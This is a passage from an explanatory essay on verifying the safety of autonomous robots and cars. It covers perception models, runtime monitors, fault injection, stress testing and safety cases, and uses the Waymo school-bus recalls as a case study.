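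Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 approaches in a week to rooms whose patients have not consented, with no alarms. At each one it has a 1% chance of entering wrongly. (These figures are invented.) The chance of at least one wrongful entry depends on whether the errors share a cause:

| How the errors are related | Calculation | Chance of at least one wrongful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ | 63.4% |
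| Shared within each group of ten approaches | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ | 9.6% |
| Shared by all 100 approaches | 1 − 0.99 | 1% |

The robot averages one wrongful entry a week in all three cases. If all the errors share a cause, such as a fault in the records system, 99 weeks in 100 pass without a wrongful entry, and in the other week the robot enters all 100 rooms. The last row has the lowest probability of any wrongful entry in a week but the worst possible week, so the hospital should also ask how many wrongful entries a single fault could cause.

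If errors are independent, keeping the weekly chance of a wrong entry below 1% requires an error rate of no more than about one in 10,000 approaches. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 tests without an error.

The measured error rate is also uncertain. If the robot makes ten errors in 1,000 tests, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If errors are independent, the corresponding weekly chance of a wrongful entry ranges from 38% to 84%, and quoting only 63.4% would hide that range.

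Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, put such intervals into the model. They simulated a car that brakes when a neural network detects a stationary obstacle, and built the perception model in three steps:

1. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bands.
2. They calculated a confidence interval for the detection rate in each band. The more bands there are, the more confidence each one needs. With 20 bands, 95% confidence in the whole model requires 99.75% in each.
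3. They widened each interval, because the detection rate also changes within a band.

PRISM then computed a range for the probability of avoiding a collision. To check this range, the researchers ran the braking system 500 times, and 330 of the runs ended in a collision.

| Perception model | Did the calculated range agree with the test runs? |
|---|---|
| Single measured rates | Never |
| Intervals without the widening | Only with narrow bands |
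| Widened intervals | With every band width |

This is strong evidence against using single measured rates in a safety calculation. The evidence for the widened intervals is more limited. The perception data were 181,000 readings from 500 approaches to the same red Toyota. Many of the readings must have been nearly identical, but the interval calculation assumes they are independent tests. The widening also assumes that a simple curve describes how fast the detection rate changes with distance.

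### Checking whether the proof applies somewhere new

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build a similar model and add a test for new environments. They collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there lie within the original intervals. Engineers might then be able to say, for example, with 90% confidence that the robot has at least a 99% probability of staying safe.

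In one test, a simulated robot drove to a target whose position it could only estimate. In the original environment, the method gave a confidence of 65% to 78% that the model still fitted. It gave zero confidence in ten environments with shifted sensor errors, where the robot's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they couldn't establish whether those environments were outside the model, but a hospital would need to know about those cases. The reported confidence is also the median over all parts of the area, so the model may fit much worse in a particular corridor where the robot meets people.

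The robot reached the target in every run in the original environment, but the proof guaranteed a success rate of only 58%. The guarantee also depends on how finely engineers divide the area into squares, so a low figure may reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous robot. In a separate comparison, squares with sides of 1.0 gave a guaranteed success rate of 3.6%, while squares with sides of 0.5 gave 99.98%.

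Finer models soon become too large. In the second test, a camera estimated the position of a simulated car climbing a hill. Although the model tracked only position and speed, it had 1,008 squares and about 23,000 transitions, and took five minutes to build on a laptop. Peper and colleagues call scalability the most obvious limitation of their approach. The reported guarantee of 99.91% is for a car that starts high on the hill, already at or near full speed.

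### Contracts for perception

Engineers can keep the neural network out of the proof with a perception contract, which lists the outputs that the perception system may produce in each situation. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a map M from each true state x to a set of permitted outputs M(x). The contract has to meet two conditions:

- In the environments it covers, the real perception system produces only outputs in M(x).
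- The robot stays safe whichever of those outputs it receives.

Tests of the perception system provide evidence for the first condition, and the safety proof establishes the second. If engineers retrain the network, they must repeat the tests but not the proof. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

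For Rule A, the contract could require the scanner to report a person's distance to within 0.2 m, in a reading at most 0.1 s old. Engineers can also choose the robot's behaviour first, then calculate how accurate the scanner must be. Rule A requires a distance of 2.88 m before allowing for sensor error. If the hospital wants the robot to drive at full speed whenever it measures at least 3.0 m, the error may be at most 0.12 m. A scanner accurate only to within 0.2 m would not meet that contract, even if its average error were below 0.12 m.

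A single missed person violates a contract of this kind, so a contract for a real scanner has to include a miss rate. The earlier questions about shared errors and confidence intervals then apply to that rate. Other failures are harder to specify in a contract. Farrell and colleagues report that existing specification languages don't capture what it means for a whole computer-vision system to be correct, and they call for new ones.

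### Monitoring the model

A robot can check some of a proof's assumptions while it operates. ModelPlex, the method Strauss and Mitsch used, derives a monitor from the proved model. The monitor compares the robot's previous state with its current one and tests whether the model allows that change. If the model allows it, the safety proof covers the new state too. Engineers do the difficult mathematics in advance, so the robot only has to put its measurements into a formula.

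Strauss and Mitsch tried this on a simulated car whose faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have braked. The monitor raised an alarm at that step. The car continued to follow the faulty controller and hit the car ahead, but braking at the alarm would have prevented the collision.

Sensor noise makes such comparisons less certain. Suppose the delivery robot's speed readings can be wrong by up to 0.02 m/s, so the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.04 m/s. When the robot brakes fully, it should slow by 1.0 m/s every second on a dry floor, but it slows by only 0.5 m/s every second on a wet one.

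| Time since braking began | Measured fall in speed, dry floor | Measured fall in speed, wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.06–0.14 m/s | 0.01–0.09 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 0.16–0.24 m/s | 0.06–0.14 m/s |

After 0.1 s the ranges overlap, so a drop in speed of 0.08 m/s could mean either floor. After 0.2 s the robot can tell the floors apart, but if it is braking for a person, that is too late to find out that it needs twice the braking distance. It could instead test the floor in each corridor by braking fully for 0.2 s in an empty stretch before it relies on the dry-floor distance.

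*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends these monitors to handle uncertain sensors and imprecise actuators. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the system stays safe if a fallback controller reacts when a monitor detects a violation. The fallback must still work in the conditions that triggered it, so it can't depend on full braking if the floor is wet.

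Ferrando and colleagues do the same for decision logic. In their example, a cruise-control program reads four true-or-false inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. This gives 16 combinations for the model checker to explore at every reading. Assuming that nobody presses both pedals at once reduces the number to 12. But if the program crashes when a driver does press both, the proof will have missed the fault. Ferrando and colleagues therefore generate a run-time monitor from the same description of the environment that the model checker used. During testing, the monitor shows the developers which assumptions were wrong. In use, it can trigger a fallback.

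### Can anyone verify the assumptions?

The main objection to these proofs is that nobody can verify their assumptions in an open world. Ferrando and colleagues accept that a model of the real environment is always incomplete. Hasuo's example is a comet that hits the car ahead and stops it instantly, a case the RSS proof leaves out. Hasuo argues that the following car would not be responsible for the collision, but even if that is correct, it doesn't protect the passengers.

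RSS needs a second argument, that the car itself behaves as responsibly as others are expected to. Hasuo gives this argument only informally, because principles such as "Don't cut in recklessly" have no exact definition. Proving that the distance is safe therefore doesn't prove that the car drives responsibly in the everyday sense.

Defenders of formal proof reply that an unproved robot depends on assumptions too, but nobody may have written them down. A proof makes them explicit, so engineers can test or monitor them. For Rule A, this works better for some assumptions than for others:

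| Assumption | Can the robot check it while operating? |
|---|---|
| The brakes slow it by at least 1.0 m/s every second | Yes, but only when it brakes fully |
| Scanner readings are at most 0.1 s old | Yes, if the clocks agree |
| Nobody walks faster than 1.6 m/s | Partly, because it may detect a running person too late |
| The scanner detects everyone | No, although a different sensor may reveal some misses |
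| Every movement command passes through the check | No, so engineers have to inspect the design |

The reply is convincing for the first two rows. For the fourth, a proof only shows how much depends on the scanner, and the hospital still needs test data and a second sensor.

Narrow operating conditions, such as separate settings for wet and dry floors, make the assumptions more realistic. Farrell and colleagues find that most autonomous systems in use operate under substantial restrictions, and they consider this often a sensible engineering choice.

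The delivery robot would need model checking for Rule B's logic, a theorem for Rule A's distances, and probabilities for its speech detector. Farrell and colleagues say it is an open question how to combine results from different methods into one level of confidence. At a minimum, each proof's assumptions have to match what the other parts of the system deliver. For example, if the theorem assumes that readings are at most 0.1 s old, the delay budget has to guarantee that.

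Assumptions can also become false after the proof is finished. Farrell and colleagues warn that changes in a robot's surroundings can invalidate earlier verification. The hospital should therefore name a person responsible for each assumption. For example, someone should be responsible for telling the engineers before the cleaning staff switch to a new floor polish.

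## Testing the whole system and watching it in use

Tests of the whole robot can provide evidence for the proofs' assumptions, such as that the scanner detects a patient in a wheelchair. But when such a test fails, the fault could be in any of many parts, so engineers should start with almost everything simulated and add real parts in stages.

| Stage | What the testers supply | Faults it can reveal |
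|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule logic | Perfect facts, such as "consent missing, no alarm" | A badly written rule, or software that misapplies it |
| 2. Injected faults | The same facts, made noisy, late or missing | Too little allowance for error and delay, or a fallback that doesn't start |
| 3. Scenario search | A simulator and a program that looks for trouble | Combinations that nobody thought of |
| 4. Hardware | The real robot, with actors and dummies in an empty ward | Blind spots, weak brakes, an overloaded processor |
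| 5. Supervised operation | Real deliveries, with a staff member beside the robot | Wrong assumptions about patients and staff |

The first stage can cover every combination of facts. Rule B depends on three true-or-false facts (an entry request, missing consent and an alarm), which gives eight combinations. Testers should add cases in which a fact changes partway through, such as an alarm that starts ten seconds after the request. A nurse should write down the expected result for each case. If the programmer writes them, any misreading of the rule may end up in both the code and the expected results, and the robot will pass despite the error.

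Real sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that simulators struggle to copy, so Hoss and colleagues consider real-world perception tests essential. Such a test needs a reference system that observes the same scene more accurately. For the delivery robot, this could be ceiling cameras that track everyone in the corridor. Hoss and colleagues also describe a UN regulation for automated lane keeping that calls for tests with small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of the sensors' view. An independent technical service chooses the exact parameters, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for one known test.

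During supervised operation, a staff member carries a stop button. Each time they press it, engineers replay the log to find out whether the enforcer would have acted in time. As evidence builds up that the enforcer acts in time, the hospital can move that person to the nurses' station and then put them on call by phone.

### Corrupting the data on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately feeding a system bad data or disabling one of its parts. Each test needs an expected response, which the delivery robot's delay budget and fallback table already supply:

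| Injected fault | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Distance readings too long by up to 0.2 m | The robot still stops before the person reaches it |
| One missing scan | It continues with the previous reading |
| Two missing scans in a row | It starts the fallback |
| The monitor crashes | It starts to brake within 0.3 s of the last approved scan |
| The scanner's clock runs 50 ms fast | A separate clock check raises an alarm |
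| No signal from the alarm system for more than 2 s | It tells staff that it can't answer alarms |
| No contact with the patient records for more than 10 minutes | It treats consent as missing |

A robot is more likely to fail the clock test than any other, because the monitor can't detect the fault from the timestamps alone.

Testers should also go beyond the limits in the table. With an error of 0.3 m the robot may break Rule A, and the hospital needs to know by how much and whether anything detects it. Replaying message losses recorded on the hospital's own network is better than deleting messages at random, because real losses often come in bursts and random ones rarely last long enough to trigger a fallback.

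### Searching for likely failures

Testers inject only the faults they think of. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the robot's surroundings and earns a better score for making the robot fail in a plausible way. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At every step, the program chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and speed. The scoring had three parts:

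- A run that ended in a collision cost nothing at the end.
- A run without a collision cost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end.
- Each step along the way cost more points the more unusual the chosen movements and errors were.

The program therefore looked for collisions that needed only fairly ordinary disturbances. It didn't need to see inside the car's software.

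Many of the collisions it found were of little use to engineers, because the car had done nothing wrong. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of a car that was already slowing down. Corso and colleagues then changed the scoring so that a collision counted only if the car had broken the RSS rules for more than a set share of the run. They sampled 1,000 runs from each version. With the new scoring, the car had behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them it had done so for over a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise made the car fail to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

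The new scoring makes the first of those results almost automatic, but the result does show that the search can find failures that engineers could fix. A hospital should still look at the collisions that the scoring filters out, because a patient who walks into a robot gets hurt even when the robot is not at fault. Several such cases at doorways would be a good reason to make the robot slow down there. The simulated car reacted instantly, so the search could not find failures caused by late data. For the delivery robot, the program should control the delay as well.

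The search also tended to find the same failure repeatedly. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, it mostly found cases where the first car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to the car. Corso and colleagues therefore gave extra points for failures in which the cars and pedestrians followed different paths from those in earlier failures.

### Searching by margin

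Falsification is a related method that starts from a rule written in temporal logic. The software calculates the margin by which a simulated run keeps or breaks the rule. For a rule that must always hold, the run's margin is the smallest margin at any moment. If two requirements must both hold, the smaller margin counts, and if either is enough, the larger one counts. The software then changes the conditions of the simulation to reduce the margin, and a negative margin means it has found a failure.

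Suppose a person walks towards the delivery robot, which brakes when it measures the 3.08 m that Rule A requires. With a response time of ρ seconds, it really needs 2.1 + 2.6ρ metres. The search might try these runs:

| Run | Reading too long by | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0.30 s | 0.20 m |
| 2 | 0.10 m | 0.30 s | 0.10 m |
| 3 | 0.10 m | 0.32 s | 0.05 m |
| 4 | 0.15 m | 0.34 s | −0.05 m |

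With perfect readings, a response time of 0.34 s would have left a margin of about 0.10 m. The robot would therefore have passed a test of delay alone, even though it had exceeded its delay budget by 40 ms.

Rule B gives the search less guidance, because consent is either given or missing. Engineers can use the rule's deadline instead. A robot that enters 14 seconds after an alarm has a margin of six seconds, and the search can look for delays that would use up that margin, such as those caused by a slow door or a crowded corridor.

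Adaptive stress testing favours likely failures, while falsification looks for the case with the worst margin. Falsification may therefore produce unrealistic cases, such as a patient running at 10 m/s, so testers have to limit it to conditions that could occur. Neither method replaces a proof, because a search that finds nothing may have been too short.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
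|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | Per situation in which the rule applied | A quiet week has few violations because it has few such situations |
| Missed interventions | Share of dangerous situations in which the enforcer did not act | The robot can't count people it never detected |
| Needless interventions | Share of all interventions with no real danger | Removing them may also remove necessary ones |
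| Fallback frequency | Separately for slowing, stopping and calling staff | One total hides how much work falls on nurses |
| Reaction time | The slowest cases, timed from the event itself | An average hides the delays that cause collisions |
| Tasks completed | Deliveries finished on time without help | A reckless robot may score well |

A single accuracy figure can't replace separate measures of missed and unneeded interventions. In an invented trial, the robot approaches people 10,000 times, and intervention is needed in 100 of those approaches. The enforcer acts in 98 of the 100 and also in 297 of the other 9,900. It is right 97% of the time, but an enforcer that never acted would be right 99% of the time. The missed-intervention rate is 2%, which may be too high. Nurses would see no good reason for about three in four of the interventions.

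### How much 750 clean tests prove

Suppose a robot passes 750 tests without a failure. If each case has a probability p of failing, the chance that all 750 pass is (1 − p)⁷⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/750) ≈ 0.4%

With no failures in 750 test cases, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.4%, or one case in 250. One failure would raise that limit to about 0.63%. If the delivery robot faces 100 such cases a week, a rate of 0.4% would mean one failure every two and a half weeks on average.

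The calculation requires tests that are independent and represent real use. The 750 cases that SLEEC@run.time passed had randomly assigned conditions, which the test program supplied to the enforcer. The 0.4% bound is reasonable for errors in applying the rules to cases generated that way, but it doesn't carry over to a ward. Conditions there don't occur at random, since most patients are asleep at night and one emergency can set off several alarms. The robot must also detect the conditions itself. If it misread an important one in 2% of cases, its failure rate could be five times the bound, even with no error in the rule software.

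Physical tests can violate the independence requirement too. Sending the same actor down the same corridor 750 times may provide little more information than the first few runs. If a test fails and engineers repair the software, the count starts again because the earlier passes were for a different version.

### A simple rule on the road

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. This rule is easier than Rule B because flashing red lights and an extended arm show when it applies. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has had trouble with it since 2025.

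Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes how this went wrong. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car stopping for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

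In SLEEC terms, the duty to keep out of the way had become a defeater for the duty to stay stopped. The update reversed that priority. A first-stage test in which "the bus is signalling" and "the car may be blocking it" were both true should have exposed the fault. The feature predated the August release, so the fault was already in the logic when a change elsewhere in the software brought it out.

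The update didn't end the problem. Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passings by late November, according to an email to Waymo from Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. By mid-January the total was 24, School Transportation News reported in *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opened an inquiry that month and later extended it to another passing that happened on 25 March (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

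On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the software fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

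NHTSA's statement is strong evidence that the passings continued, but it doesn't show that they became more frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and regulators had longer than that afterwards to collect incidents. Judging the fix requires the number of passings per encounter with a signalling bus. Waymo has said its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Carrier Management, 2026), but that figure may include buses with their lights off. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

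Waymo's figure is also incomplete, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it. The first event in Waymo's recall report, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. Cameras on the buses provide better evidence, because they don't depend on what the car detected.

### What caused the passings

| Possible cause | What is known | What is not known |
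|---|---|---|
| Perception | Waymo said that a car in Atlanta in September 2025 could not see the stop sign or flashing lights | Whether cars misread the signals in later cases |
| Decision logic | Waymo found that its cars put not blocking the bus ahead of staying stopped, and changed this | Whether this fault, or a similar one, caused any passing after the fix |
| Remote staff | On 12 January 2026, a remote worker wrongly told a car that the bus was not signalling | Why the worker got it wrong, and how many other cases involved remote staff |

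The perception explanation comes from Waymo's account in *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior*. The car had pulled out of a driveway and crossed in front of the bus from its right side.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an automated car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

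In that case the car had enough evidence to stop and ask, but a person's wrong answer overrode it. Because a wrong "no" could have killed a child and a wrong "yes" would only have caused a short wait, the car should have required more than one answer before moving. It could have waited until its own cameras showed the arms folding back. The same applies if a remote operator tells the delivery robot that a patient has agreed to let it in.

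Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, which supports Waymo's defence that its November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). If that is true, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce the danger to children. But the law doesn't excuse a driver because others do worse, and one bad release can give thousands of cars the same fault at once. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all, but it is a poor reason to leave a known fault in place.

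In November 2026, Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The second fault resembles the school-bus problem because the cars again moved off too soon, but the causes may differ.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that conclusion into claims and gives the evidence for each. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, takes this approach. According to Hoss and colleagues, who reviewed a draft of it, the standard lists claims that a manufacturer must support but leaves most of the methods open. For the claim that perception works well enough, the evidence must include at least the rates of missed objects and false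 detections.

For the delivery robot, the main claims could be:

| Claim | Evidence | What should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules say what the hospital means | Review by nurses and patients, and checks for conflicts and gaps | A complaint, or a situation that no rule covers |
| The software applies the rules correctly | Model checking and tests of the rule logic | Any software release, including one that changes only the planner |
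| The distances are large enough | The proof for Rule A, delay measurements and braking tests | A response time above 0.3 s, worn brakes or a new floor polish |
| The scanner detects people often enough | Hardware tests against a reference system | A missed person, a new sensor or new equipment on the ward |
| The fallbacks work | Fault injection and drills with staff | An unanswered call, or fewer nurses on a shift |
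| The robot keeps its rules in use | Logs, incident reports and outside observations | A violation, or a sudden rise in fallbacks |

The argument also has to cover accidents that happen without an equipment fault. Hoss and colleagues explain that ISO 26262, the main car standard for electronic faults, doesn't cover badly designed behaviour in a car that is working. Under a companion standard, ISO/PAS 21448, manufacturers should look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour in a car without a fault. Waymo's recall involved this kind of problem, since the company said the sensors remained fully functional as the cars passed the buses.

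Retesting everything after each release would be slow and expensive. According to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, Waymo argues that recall procedures don't suit software that developers improve continuously. In the school bus case, the company updated its whole affected fleet within 18 days of deciding to, much faster than a garage could repair 3,000 cars. But an earlier update had caused the problem by changing prediction in a way that may have seemed unrelated to school buses. A reasonable compromise for the hospital is to rerun the simulated stages automatically for every release, and to repeat the hardware tests whenever a change could affect sensing, timing or braking.

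The safety case should also state in advance what the robot may do while a claim is under review. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools during pick-up and drop-off times, and Wilson reports that Waymo declined. That restriction would have kept most of the service running while the company looked for the cause. After a wrongful entry, the hospital could let the delivery robot keep working in the corridors but require a nurse to open every patient's door until the engineers have explained what happened.
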